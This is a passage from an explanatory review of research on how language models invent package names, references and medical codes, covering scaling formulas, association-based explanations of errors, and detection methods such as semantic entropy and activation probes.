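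In the programming language Rust, code refers to built-in modules and outside packages in similar ways, so a model can easily mistake one for the other. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, tested 14 models and found four recurring patterns of false names, which they think come from systematic confusions rather than random error. The models gave false names at similar rates, which would fit a shared cause but doesn't show that they gave the same names.

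False references can combine both kinds of error, pairing a recalled author with a title built from stock phrases. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* gives the example of a plausible but nonexistent paper on "induction heads in GPT-2" credited to "N. Nanda", probably Neel Nanda, who works on such subjects.

Rephrasing the question can help separate the two explanations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes *confabulation*, in which a model gets the answer wrong however the question is phrased, from *semantic illusion*, in which it can answer correctly when the question is rephrased. If a model gives a false package name in one reply and the right name in another, that suggests it had the information but failed to recall it. Getting the name wrong every time is weaker evidence that the model lacks the information, because nobody can try every possible wording.

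Researchers could also keep the form of a request fixed and change only its subject. A false name that still appears after the change is probably a default rather than an error of recall. Predicting defaults requires counting the names that each version of the model produces most often. To predict an error of recall, researchers need to know which real items the request evokes and how strongly those items lead to a false one, which free association measures for a DRM list.

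## What predicts where fabrication occurs?

Researchers have tried to predict models' errors from model size, how much people have written about a subject, and how often words occur together in training text. The first two predict fairly well how error rates vary between models and subjects. Word co-occurrence more closely resembles the backward associative strength that predicts false memories in people, and it sometimes predicts which wrong answer a model will give. But researchers have tested few of these predictions on new data, and a recent study of medical codes found almost no effect of frequency.

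### Model size and the amount written on a topic

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The models produced 8,913 references. SourceVerify, a checking service, compared each reference's details with several catalogues, and another model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic.

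Each reference received a quality score from 0 to 1, which is its authenticity multiplied by its relevance. Correct details raise the authenticity score and contradicted ones lower it. The team then fitted this formula to the average scores:

quality = σ(a × log₁₀ P + b × log₁₀ S + c)

P is the number of weights in the model, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The fit used 16 "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The fitted values were a = 1.48, b = 0.46 and c = −5.19, which make sense only if P is in billions.

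For a model with 70 billion weights and the topic of climate change, which has 1,222,665 works, the sum in brackets is 1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 6.087 − 5.19 = 0.34, and σ(0.34) is 0.58. The team also fitted the formula to a simpler outcome, whether the title exactly matches a real paper, and got a = 2.08, b = 0.52 and c = −6.05. The table shows what both versions predict.

| Model size | Topic | Predicted quality | Predicted share of real titles |
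|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Climate change | 0.26 | 27% |
| 8 billion | School dropout prevention in rural areas | 0.04 | 3% |
| 70 billion | Climate change | 0.58 | 72% |
| 70 billion | School dropout prevention in rural areas | 0.15 | 19% |

The last column is more useful for predicting fabrication, because a real paper cited with the wrong year or journal can also get a low quality score. In the quality formula, making the model ten times larger raises the score as much as switching to a topic with about 1,600 times as many works.

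Smith and colleagues explain the formula through *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts overlap, so recalling one also weakly activates others. In a space of N dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which sets the level of noise. The model recalls a concept if its signal, which grows with its frequency in training, is stronger than the noise. A larger model has more dimensions and therefore less noise.

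This theory suggests the formula but doesn't prove it, and the team chose the S-shaped curve partly for convenience. In the theory, noise comes from everything the model has stored, whereas in the neighbour-count result of Ray Barman and colleagues, similar facts interfere with each other. General noise can explain why a model fails to recall a paper, but not which false title it will produce instead.

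### How well does the formula fit?

The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality across 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42%, and the number of works adds 18 percentage points. Within single model families, the reported figures are 74% to 94%, but each comes from a line fitted to only three to six models, so they are weak evidence of how well the formula would do on another model.

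Smith and colleagues did not hold back any data to test the formula, but their results for other models allow a rough check. They left DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, out of the fit because it uses only some of its weights for each token. The formula predicts a quality of 0.91 for it on climate change and 0.56 on rural school dropout, and the model scored 0.90 and 0.43. The formula is much less accurate for GPT-OSS 120B, which has the same kind of design. It predicts an average of about 0.50, but the model scored 0.14.

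The formula can also be inaccurate for the dense models used to fit it. It predicts an average quality of 0.17 for a model with eight billion weights, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05. Something other than size, probably the training data, caused this sixfold difference. Testing a new model on a few topics first would help anyone trying to forecast its errors.

The study is also correlational. Newer models often have both more weights and better training data, and the number of works on a topic is only a stand-in for how often that topic appears in training. Smith is a co-founder of SourceVerify, so the other four researchers ran the comparison with human checkers. SourceVerify matched 94.4% of the human ratings. Every mismatch was a real paper that it failed to confirm, so the scores may slightly overstate the errors.

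The weakest models' false items were somewhat predictable. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared for all 24 topics. These look like default names rather than errors of recall, since the topic made little difference, so a forecaster could guess the surname without knowing the subject.

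### Is there a safe number of citations?

Frequency matters within topics as well as between them. In the study by Smith and colleagues, the papers that Llama 3.1 8B referenced correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. Larger models evidently recall less-cited papers.

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinate or Memorize?*, examined how well known a paper must be for a model to recall it reliably. GPT-4.1 generated references to five recent papers in each of 20 areas of computer science, and 81 of the 100 papers existed. Niimi measured how similar each of those 81 references was to the true one. Similarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. A fitted S-shaped curve had its midpoint at about 90 citations, and Niimi reports nearly word-for-word recall above 1,248 citations.

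Neither number is a safe cut-off. The figure of 1,248 is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the group that the model recalled almost perfectly, so a different sample would give a different number. GPT-4.1 still got details wrong for papers with 2,613, 3,143 and 12,218 citations. Other models would also have different thresholds, because recall varies so much with model size.

Another problem with using citation counts to predict invented papers is that an invented paper has none. Niimi scored each of the 100 references 2 if it was correct, 1 if some details were wrong and 0 if the paper did not exist. References above the median of 818 citations averaged 1.245, and the rest averaged 0.725. But the 19 invented papers probably all fell in the lower group. If so, the real papers in that group averaged about 1.16, and most of the gap disappears. The correlation of 0.75 leaves out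 the invented papers, which avoids this problem but also means it can't show when a model will invent one.

Citation counts don't measure how similar a paper's title is to others, and one error suggests that this similarity matters. GPT-4.1 credited Ian Goodfellow and others with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". No paper has that title, and Niimi treats it as a garbled reference to a real paper with 19,612 citations. Several other famous papers and surveys have similar names, and the model seems to have merged them. A model can therefore confuse a paper with similarly named ones even when that paper is very common in the training data.

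### When a common answer displaces a rarer one

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) examines this kind of competition. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un", who is a politician. "North Korea" suggested his name so strongly that the word "singer" had little effect on the answer. The researchers call this *overshadowing*.

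They studied it by training models on made-up data in which they controlled the competition. In one set, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul. A model that answers "Dubai" when asked about the Istanbul event has let the common answer displace the rare one. The team measured the error as a ratio:

R = how often the model wrongly gives the common answer ÷ how often it correctly gives the common answer

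Three variables predicted R:

- *Relative popularity* is the number of training examples with the common answer divided by the number with the rare one. In the Dubai example it is 5.
- *Relative length* compares the whole prompt with the part that should change the answer. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven tokens, of which only "singer" rules out a politician, so the relative length is 7.
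- *Model size* is the number of weights.

R rose linearly with the logarithm of each variable. For popularity, the law is R = α × log(P/P_c), where α and P_c are constants fitted to the data and P is now the popularity ratio. Increasing that ratio from 5:1 to 10:1 should therefore raise R by as much as increasing it from 50:1 to 100:1.

Zhang and colleagues fitted their law to models trained from scratch on random tokens, then tested it by predicting error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences about places, times, logic and other subjects. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, so a true rate of 50% would typically be predicted as between 46% and 54%. Predicting new results is a stronger test than fitting old ones. However, the researchers had set the popularity and length ratios themselves, and they say nobody can yet measure popularity precisely for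 real-world knowledge.

They also asked the open model OLMo questions such as "Tell me some outstanding female AI scientists", and its answer included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. By their count, OLMo's training data contained 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. The paper gives only five such cases, and this one may show missing knowledge more than competition, since the data had no mentions of female AI scientists to compete with the male ones.

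Larger models made more errors in this study, which seems to contradict Smith and colleagues, who found that they made fewer. Both results could be right. Larger models can store more papers, which helps when the difficulty is remembering. They may also generalise more strongly from a common association when it competes with a rare one in the prompt. Nobody has varied both the difficulty of remembering and the competition between associations in the same experiment, so a forecaster can't assume that a larger model will make fewer errors on every kind of question.

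### Tracing an error to words in the prompt

Overshadowing predicts how often a common answer will win, but the researcher has to know in advance which answers are competing. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, start from an error and work back to the words that caused it. They measure the association between some words s in the prompt and some words o in the answer:

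Ψ(o, s) = log [ p(o in the answer | s in the prompt) ÷ p(o in the answer) ]

In one of their examples, mentioning *The Lion King* makes a model more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film, even when the prompt describes someone else. Suppose the model normally names him in 1% of answers, but in 5% when the prompt mentions the film, a ratio of 5. If clues act independently, their ratios multiply, so a second clue with a ratio of 4 would raise the share of answers naming him to 20%.

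The numerator of that fraction has the same form as backward associative strength, but the human measure averages over the words on the list, while Sun and colleagues sum the logarithms. Both measures model an error as the joint effect of several cues.

To find the responsible words, the team made hundreds of versions of each prompt by swapping in similar words, then searched for the combination most closely tied to the error. The errors came from HALoGEN, a benchmark by Ravichander and colleagues that includes false packages and references. When the team kept half of each prompt and replaced the rest with other text, the same false answer came back 46.5% of the time for a 70B Llama model and 42.5% for OLMo 7B. The best existing method for identifying important words reached 19.8% and 27.5%, respectively.

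Some errors persisted even when the prompt was almost meaningless. When asked to summarise a paper from its web address alone, GPT-4o instead described a famous paper on Adam, an optimisation method. It still did so when the researchers replaced the request with random words and kept little more than the general form of the address and the first digits of the paper's number. The number was evidently a strong cue, perhaps because it encodes the year and month, and the Adam paper was among the best known from around then.

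OLMo's training data is public, so Sun and colleagues could check where these associations came from. For each pair of cue and error, they measured the share of documents containing the cue that also contained the false answer. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the cue reproduced the error.

That is very close to the 0.73 correlation between backward strength and false recall, but only the psychologists were predicting errors. They measured word associations in one group of people and used them to predict another group's errors on lures named in advance. Sun and colleagues started with errors the model had already made and searched for cues that would reproduce them. They did not list the answers a prompt might evoke and predict which would appear.

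The method is also limited for invented names because a false title that appears in no training document has a measured association of zero with the prompt, however likely the model is to write it. These counts could still help predict false package names, which Ravichander and colleagues often found word for word in training data. For invented papers, a forecaster would have to count the prompt's associations with their parts, such as surnames and stock phrases, and then work out how the model will combine them.

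### Clues that favour the wrong person

*When the Wrong Key Wins* by Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) explains errors using both an answer's frequency and its link to the prompt. In their example, a model must choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton. The researchers suspect that the model links Warner Bros. more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart.

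Their formula for the odds of a right answer has two parts:

p(right) ÷ p(wrong) ∝ [frequency of right ÷ frequency of wrong] × [p(clues | right) ÷ p(clues | wrong)]

Suppose the training data links the clues three times as strongly with the right person, but the wrong person appears six times as often. The odds for the right person are 3/6, so the model favours the wrong person two to one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) develops the underlying theory and calls the more frequent but wrong association a *shortcut key*.

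By Bayes' rule, multiplying the two parts compares how strongly the clues bring each person to mind. The whole formula is therefore this research's nearest equivalent to backward strength. The second part alone measures the association from the person to the clues, as forward strength does from the lure to the list.

The evidence fits this comparison fairly well. Tong and colleagues had a model describe pairs of real scientists and measured how much more often it mentioned a clue for one than for the other. The average gap was 34 percentage points for questions the model got wrong and 32 for those it got right. The link from person to clue was therefore almost as strong in correct answers as in errors, much as forward strength does little to predict false memories. Pairs of clues pushed the model in opposite directions more often in wrong answers (19.3%) than in right ones (13.7%).

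An experiment supports the role of frequency. Researchers gave three models further training on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people, and varied how often each person appeared with a particular fact. The more uneven the exposure, the more strongly the fact biased the model towards the person it had appeared with most. The same training data produced this bias in all three models, but it was about ten times as large in Ministral-3 as in Llama 3.2.

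Tong and colleagues also trained a detector only on scientists and found that it worked on athletes, musicians and buildings. It examines an answer the model has already chosen, so it does not predict the error in advance. The main questions also offer a choice between two real people, so to predict an invented name this way, a forecaster would first need a list of names the clues might suggest.

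### Why frequency fails for medical codes

Frequency hardly mattered in a test of newer models, which is surprising given the evidence above. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on phrases from 68 hospital discharge summaries. The models had to give the code for each phrase in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. Between 13.6% and 19.3% of the codes they gave did not exist in the current US edition.

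Rarer concepts had more invented codes, but the correlation was only −0.039, so rarity accounted for about 0.15% of the variation. How often the exact phrase occurred made no significant difference. Very specific concepts produced slightly more errors than general ones, with a correlation of 0.09.

The contrast with Smith and colleagues has several likely causes, and the most important is probably what the researchers counted. Born and colleagues estimated frequency by running a commercial program over 100,000 discharge summaries and counting the concepts it found. Doctors write "hypertension" very often but seldom write its code beside it, so a model could be trained on millions of uses of the word and very few examples of the code it has to produce.

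Earlier work supports this explanation. *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs* (2024) proposed that models would do better on codes that appear often in the medical literature. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on two other catalogues and reported that exposure to the codes themselves was the strongest predictor of success. Both models failed almost every time on terms absent from the literature. Frequency may therefore be a good predictor if researchers count occurrences of the item the model has to produce as well as the words that should evoke it.

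The analysis may also have hidden a real effect. Born and colleagues appear to have used raw counts, while Smith and Niimi used logarithms. When a few concepts are hundreds of times as common as the rest, a straight line fitted to raw counts can miss a steady trend. Many concepts also appeared only once or twice in the test, so their error rates were very noisy. Smith and colleagues reduced such noise by averaging up to ten references for each topic.

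The tasks also differ in how much choice they give the model. A model asked for ten papers on climate change can choose the ones it remembers best, and it has more to choose from when the topic is popular. If it is asked for the code for a phrase, it has to produce one specific code. It can't work out the digits from the phrase's meaning, and one wrong digit usually makes the code invalid. SNOMED codes end in a check digit, which is calculated from the other digits to catch typing errors. Nearly all the malformed codes in the study failed this check.

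Although frequency did not predict the errors, all three models did worst on much the same phrases, mostly abbreviations for blood tests such as MCH, RDW and MCV. One model's errors would therefore have been a good guide to where the others would go wrong. The specific codes they gave were harder to predict. The Claude models tended to make up codes in the right format or use outdated ones, while GPT-5.2 often gave codes from a different catalogue, LOINC.

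A few false codes came up many times, and the rest came up only once or a few times. Churilov found a similar pattern for software packages, where 104 names made up 42% of the false mentions. But real codes followed the same pattern, so repetition alone isn't enough to identify a false code. A list of the most common false codes would catch the repeated errors but miss most of the distinct false codes.

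### Predicting averages and predicting single errors

The table sorts these predictors by what they predict. Most predict *where* errors are common, as do the wording of a question and the rarity of a name, both of which affected acceptance in PhantomBench.

| Predictor | What it predicts | Result | Test on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size and works on the topic | How many references are wrong, and on which topics | 60% of variation | None planned |
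| Citation count | Where details of real papers are wrong | Correlation of 0.75 | None |
| Popularity, length and model size | How many rare answers a common one displaces | Average error of 8.0% | Yes, with ratios the researchers set |
| Cues in the prompt | Which false answer returns | Correlation of 0.72 with training data | New prompts, but only for known errors |
| Frequency of an answer and its link to the clues | Which of two real people a model favours | Preference rises with exposure | Detector only |
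| Frequency of a medical concept | Where codes are false | Correlation of −0.039 | None |

None of these studies predicts *which* new name a model will invent. They are also about names or answers that the model supplies or chooses, so they offer little direct help with invented names that a user supplies.

The 60% from Smith and colleagues and the 68% that seven predictors explained in the human DRM data are similar figures for different kinds of prediction. Both describe averages, the first over up to ten references and the second over many people. The human equation predicted how often people would recall a particular word, such as "sleep", while the size-and-frequency formula predicts how good a set of references will be, but not which false ones it will contain.

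Some of the remaining 40% may be due to chance. If a model has a 50% chance of giving a real title, the share of real titles in a set of ten will typically differ from 50% by about 16 percentage points. The memory researchers estimated this kind of noise by comparing two halves of their data. Smith and colleagues attribute the unexplained part to other differences between models, but they don't report a similar comparison.

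Averaging can make a predictor look much stronger. Model size explains 79% of the variation when Smith and colleagues average each model's score over all 24 topics, but only 42% when they keep the topics separate. The relationship between size and errors is the same in both cases, but averaging removes the differences between topics that size cannot explain.

The figure would be lower still for single items. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of references on two topics, and invents 30% of them on one and 70% on the other. A forecaster who knows both rates exactly can explain all the variation between the topics, but only 16% of the variation between individual references. The best guess these rates allow about whether a given reference is invented is right 70% of the time.

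Predictors that work on average can be much weaker for individual prompts. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counted how often short word sequences from prompts appear in training data. Prompts with more common sequences led to fewer hallucinations on average, but the counts alone were a weak and noisy guide. People showed the same gap in the pseudoword experiment by Gatti and colleagues, where similarity to the list produced a steady trend in errors but explained little of the variation in single responses.

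## Can a fabrication be spotted as it is written?

Even if nobody predicted a false name, software that catches it as the model writes it may prevent harm. Three signals can help: the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the agreement between repeated answers, and the activity inside the network. All three are weaker when the model gives the same false answer every time. In the scores below, 0.5 is again no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

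### Surprising words are often true

Token probability is the easiest signal to compute. If a model gave a name a low probability, it could easily have written a different one, so the name may be a guess. The usual score is −ln p, which is 0.7 for a token with a probability of 50% and 4.6 for one at 1%.

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, tested this signal on HalluEntity, a set of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 "entities" and labelled 15% of them false. These entities include ordinary words such as "he" as well as names and dates. They then had 17 other models score the text. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, at the threshold that best balances missed errors against false alarms.

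| Method | Score | False items caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 74% | 18% |
| Spread of probability over possible tokens | 0.57 | 86% | 17% |
| Token probability weighted by importance to meaning | 0.67 | 51% | 26% |
| Focus (keywords and context) | 0.78 | 66% | 38% |

Flagging every item would be right 15% of the time, and the first two methods do barely better. In a text with 1,000 items, token probability would flag about 620 to catch 111 of the 150 false ones. Many of its flags are wrong because true details, such as a little-known actor's birthplace, are often hard to predict too. The Focus method scores only keywords, adjusts for rare words and raises a token's score if it depends on suspect earlier tokens. It would flag about 260 items to catch 99 of the false ones.

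The test may understate how well token probability can detect fabrications. ChatGPT wrote the biographies but Llama scored them, and a low probability from Llama does not show that ChatGPT also gave the name a low probability. Using a larger model to score the text made almost no difference.

### Asking the same question again

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced a measure of how much a model's answers differ in meaning. They ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, and group the answers with the help of another program. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. In the simplest version, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i:

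semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where the invented conference "Methods in Intelligent Human" takes place. The answer is Vienna five times, Boston three times and Kyoto twice. The three groups contribute 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, so the semantic entropy is 1.03. Ten answers of "Vienna" would give 0, even if the wording varied, and ten different cities would give 2.30.

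All ten answers treat the conference as real. If asked whether the conference exists, the model might have said "yes" ten times, giving an entropy of 0. Checking for disagreement between answers can therefore reveal an invented detail but miss the false assumption behind it.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, scored 0.790 on average. A measure that treated every wording as a different answer scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. However, the grouping can go wrong, and in one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers.

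Longer texts take more work to check. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer those questions afresh. This detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true, but it takes many extra runs.

### Probes for long answers

A probe can score each token during the original run. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognise false names, dates and citations in long answers. At each token, the probe reads the activations h from a layer near the end of the network and computes:

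p(false) = σ(w · h + b)

Training determines w and b, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. An item's score is the highest score among its tokens.

To label the training data, the team had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each item. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84%. When the team planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labeller found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The team also counted an item as false when the search found too little information to decide, so some "false" items may be real but obscure, and the probes may partly detect obscurity.

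The table shows scores for Llama 3.3 70B. The stronger probe also trains a small set of weights added to the model.

| Answers | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with added weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, general facts | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long, medical | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short, trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

On the long factual answers, the stronger probe caught 72% of false items while flagging 10% of true ones, compared with 39% caught by semantic entropy. Training on short answers alone takes fewer resources, but it lowered scores on long answers by about 0.10.

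The probes also worked on text from other models, with scores typically falling by only 0.02 to 0.04 across the five models tested. In that case the probe measures only how its own model reacts to the text, not the internal activity of the model that wrote it. It may still work because the same false names are unfamiliar to many models, or because fabricated passages share a recognisable style, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

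Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop an answer midway and replace it with "I don't know". Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised its accuracy, but reducing errors meaningfully also lost about half of the correct answers.

### When every answer is wrong in the same way

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, such as when a model names the wrong target of the cancer drug sotorasib on some runs but the right one on others. They state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude more broadly that detection techniques measure consistency rather than correctness.

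In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They called an error consistent if the model's answer at temperature 0 and 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 were all wrong and meant the same thing. The table gives the range of scores across four models and two sets of trivia and science questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
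| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on two models | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The first row's result is almost true by definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed, so a measure of disagreement had nothing to detect. The other rows are more informative. Token probability becomes nearly useless on these consistent errors, while probes lose accuracy but still work.

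Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. If that trend continues, checking for disagreement will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

A second model helps because consistent errors often differ between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Those questions didn't test for invented names, though, and Churilov found that some invented software package names recur across models. A second model would probably help least with names that many models invent.

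Errors driven by association are also hard to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears near his name. The researchers identified such errors by blocking the flow of information from the person's name and checking whether the answer changed a lot. In Llama 3, detection methods scored 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on other errors. Training the model to decline worked on 82% of the other errors but only 33% of the association-driven ones.

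These errors are the closest in this research to a lure, although they concern real people. Part of the difficulty comes from selecting errors that depend on the subject's name as strongly as correct answers do. They made up about 16% of Llama's errors but were more common for well-known subjects.

### When most of the samples are false

Disagreement can also help a system choose between answers. In *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025) sample 20 answers to a question, turn them into vectors, and treat an answer as suspicious if it is unlike the others. Choosing the least suspicious answer reduced errors in nearly all their tests.

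They then compared true and false answers on six measures of this kind. When up to half the samples were false, the false answers looked more suspicious on every measure. When more than three-quarters were false, the true answers looked more suspicious on all six, so a system that chose the typical answer would tend to choose a false one.

This only partly supports the argument about consistent errors. One measure uses an answer's five nearest neighbours. If more than three-quarters of 20 answers are false, at most four are true, so at least two of a true answer's five neighbours must be false. True answers may therefore look isolated even if the false ones don't agree with each other. The analysis also left out questions where all 20 answers were false, which is where a perfectly consistent error would appear.

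A model can be wrong nearly every time without repeating the same error, as another result from Phillips and colleagues shows. They describe Qwen3 8B as "confidently wrong" on trivia, because when its main answer was wrong, few of the samples were right. Yet semantic entropy detected that model's trivia errors well, with a score of 0.84, so many of its false answers must have differed from one another.

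### Does the network hold a clearer signal than its output?

In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) argue that a model's internal state can reveal errors that its output probabilities don't. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to recall five-digit codes for 1,600 made-up identifiers, such as E000836. They then asked for the codes of identifiers outside the set, such as E002000. The original model declined to answer, but the trained one made up codes.

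For each identifier the model had learned, the researchers calculated a centre mᵢ, the average internal state across several wordings of the question. They then measured how far the state h for a new question was from the nearest centre:

margin = minᵢ ‖h − mᵢ‖

The margin averaged 22 for learned identifiers and 133 for unknown ones. About 13% of the made-up codes had almost no output uncertainty. A threshold on output uncertainty strict enough to catch every made-up code would also have rejected 99.5% of the correct ones, while a threshold on the margin rejected none of them.

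Nine of 100 unknown identifiers resembled lures, in that they moved the model's internal state towards the state for a similar learned identifier, as E002050 did towards E001050. Their margins averaged about 120, compared with 134 for the others. The model's response to these close copies was slightly more like its response to learned identifiers, but still very different from it.

The evidence is much weaker for real knowledge. On 196 questions about capitals, languages and continents, the margin scored a perfect 1.00 and output uncertainty scored 0.62. But the researchers calculated the centres from the same correct answers they were scoring, so each correct answer was close to a centre it had helped to define. When they used centres from the capitals alone, the margin scored 0.17 on the questions about languages, where output uncertainty scored 1.00. The margin also failed with these centres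 on questions about common misconceptions, scoring 0.48.

Liang and colleagues made a fairer comparison using ordinary trivia. On wrong answers given with almost no output uncertainty, the uncertainty measure scored 0.54 and a probe scored 0.75. The network holds some information that the output lacks, but not enough to separate true from false cleanly. These low-uncertainty errors made up a larger share of all errors in larger models, rising from 0.3% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 21% in the one with 14 billion weights.

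### When is detection enough?

All of these methods need the model to run, so none of them is a forecast. A probe that reads a name in the question, before the answer begins, comes closer to one.

Detection is enough when someone can check the item before anyone relies on it. A coding tool can look up each suspicious package before installing it, and a false alarm adds only one lookup, so even an overcautious detector is useful. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical work, as one of several layers of protection that also include having the model compose its answers from approved sources. Detection is less useful when the only possible response is to withhold the answer, because false alarms then deprive users of correct answers.

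Some decisions have to be made before a model writes the fabrication. A registry that wants to reserve false package names before attackers publish them needs a list of likely names, and a hospital choosing between models needs to know where each will fail before doctors start using it.

A forecast can also help with the errors that detection handles worst. When a model gives the same false name on every run, there is no disagreement between runs to detect, but anyone who has checked the earlier runs can predict the name. Detection is more useful for a name that changes on every run, because asking the question again is often enough to expose a fabrication that is nearly impossible to predict.

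## How should a forecast of fabrications be tested?

A direct test would start with a large set of invented names. Before querying the model, the forecaster would use each name's closeness to real names to predict how often the model will accept it as real. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The nearest study, *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, covers 3,000 questions of 15 types about invented things, such as who runs a company or which country a landmark is in.

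The researchers began with real pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. For each type of question, they fitted a linear formula that turns a model's vector for the first item into its vector for the second, and tested it on pairs they had held back. The models more often gave an answer about invented things for the types of question where the formula worked well, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 in four models. Landmarks and their countries fit such a formula closely, and one model placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. The researchers suspect that the formula makes it easy for a model to produce an answer even when the landmark isn't real.

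This uses facts about real things to predict errors about invented ones, as a forecast should. But it gives every landmark the same score, so it can't predict that a model will accept "Tedoso Hall" and reject some other invented landmark. With only 15 types of question, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.58 is also wide, running from about 0.10 to 0.84 by the standard formula. Testing predictions about individual names needs a different design, though most of the parts already exist.

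### Choosing the names

The test names should range in small steps from near copies of real names to names that resemble no particular real name. Two groups, "close" and "distant", could not show whether acceptance rises steadily with similarity or peaks in between. The low acceptance of misspelled package names suggests it may peak.

Psychologists have software for a similar job. *From vector spaces to DRM lists* (Petilli, Marelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the False Memory Generator, which builds DRM lists from word vectors instead of free association. It picks related words for people to study, averages their vectors to find the centre of the list, and sorts the remaining words by distance from that centre. In one mode, it divides these distances into bands and picks a lure at random from each.

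The spacing of the lures affects what an experiment can detect. In the first of two experiments, each list had one very close lure and five distant ones. The 57 participants falsely recognised 41% of the close lures and 8% of the distant ones. A numerical measure of closeness predicted their errors no better than sorting the lures into two categories. In the second experiment, with 58 participants and lures spread across the whole range, the numerical measure did much better than the categories, by 16 points on the Akaike criterion, but it explained only about 10% of the variation in answers.

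A language model has no studied list, so its training data has to take that role. The forecaster could collect the real names in a field, such as drugs, and count how often each appears in an open training corpus. One possible measure for a candidate name c adapts Ham and Jenkins' activation formula, where nᵢ is the count for real name xᵢ:

closeness(c) = Σ log(1 + nᵢ) × exp(−k × distance(c, xᵢ)²)

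This sum is high when many familiar names lie nearby. The forecaster should also record the distance to the nearest real name, to pick out near copies.

Petilli and colleagues recommend predictors that don't come from human ratings, since explaining one set of human judgments with another can be circular. Likewise, the vectors should not come from the answers of the model under test. Ray Barman and colleagues' memory systems produced two very different lure rates, which suggests that the choice of program also matters, so the forecaster should choose one or two programs before seeing any results.

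Several other features could pass for closeness, so names in different bands should match on them:

- *Spelling.* The False Memory Generator also accepts vectors that describe spelling, so the same method can vary meaning while holding spelling roughly constant, or the reverse.
- *Length*, in both letters and tokens.
- *Frequency of the parts* in training data.
- *Specificity.* A vague name, such as Jung and Gonen's example "purple vegetable", invites a model to explain the words.

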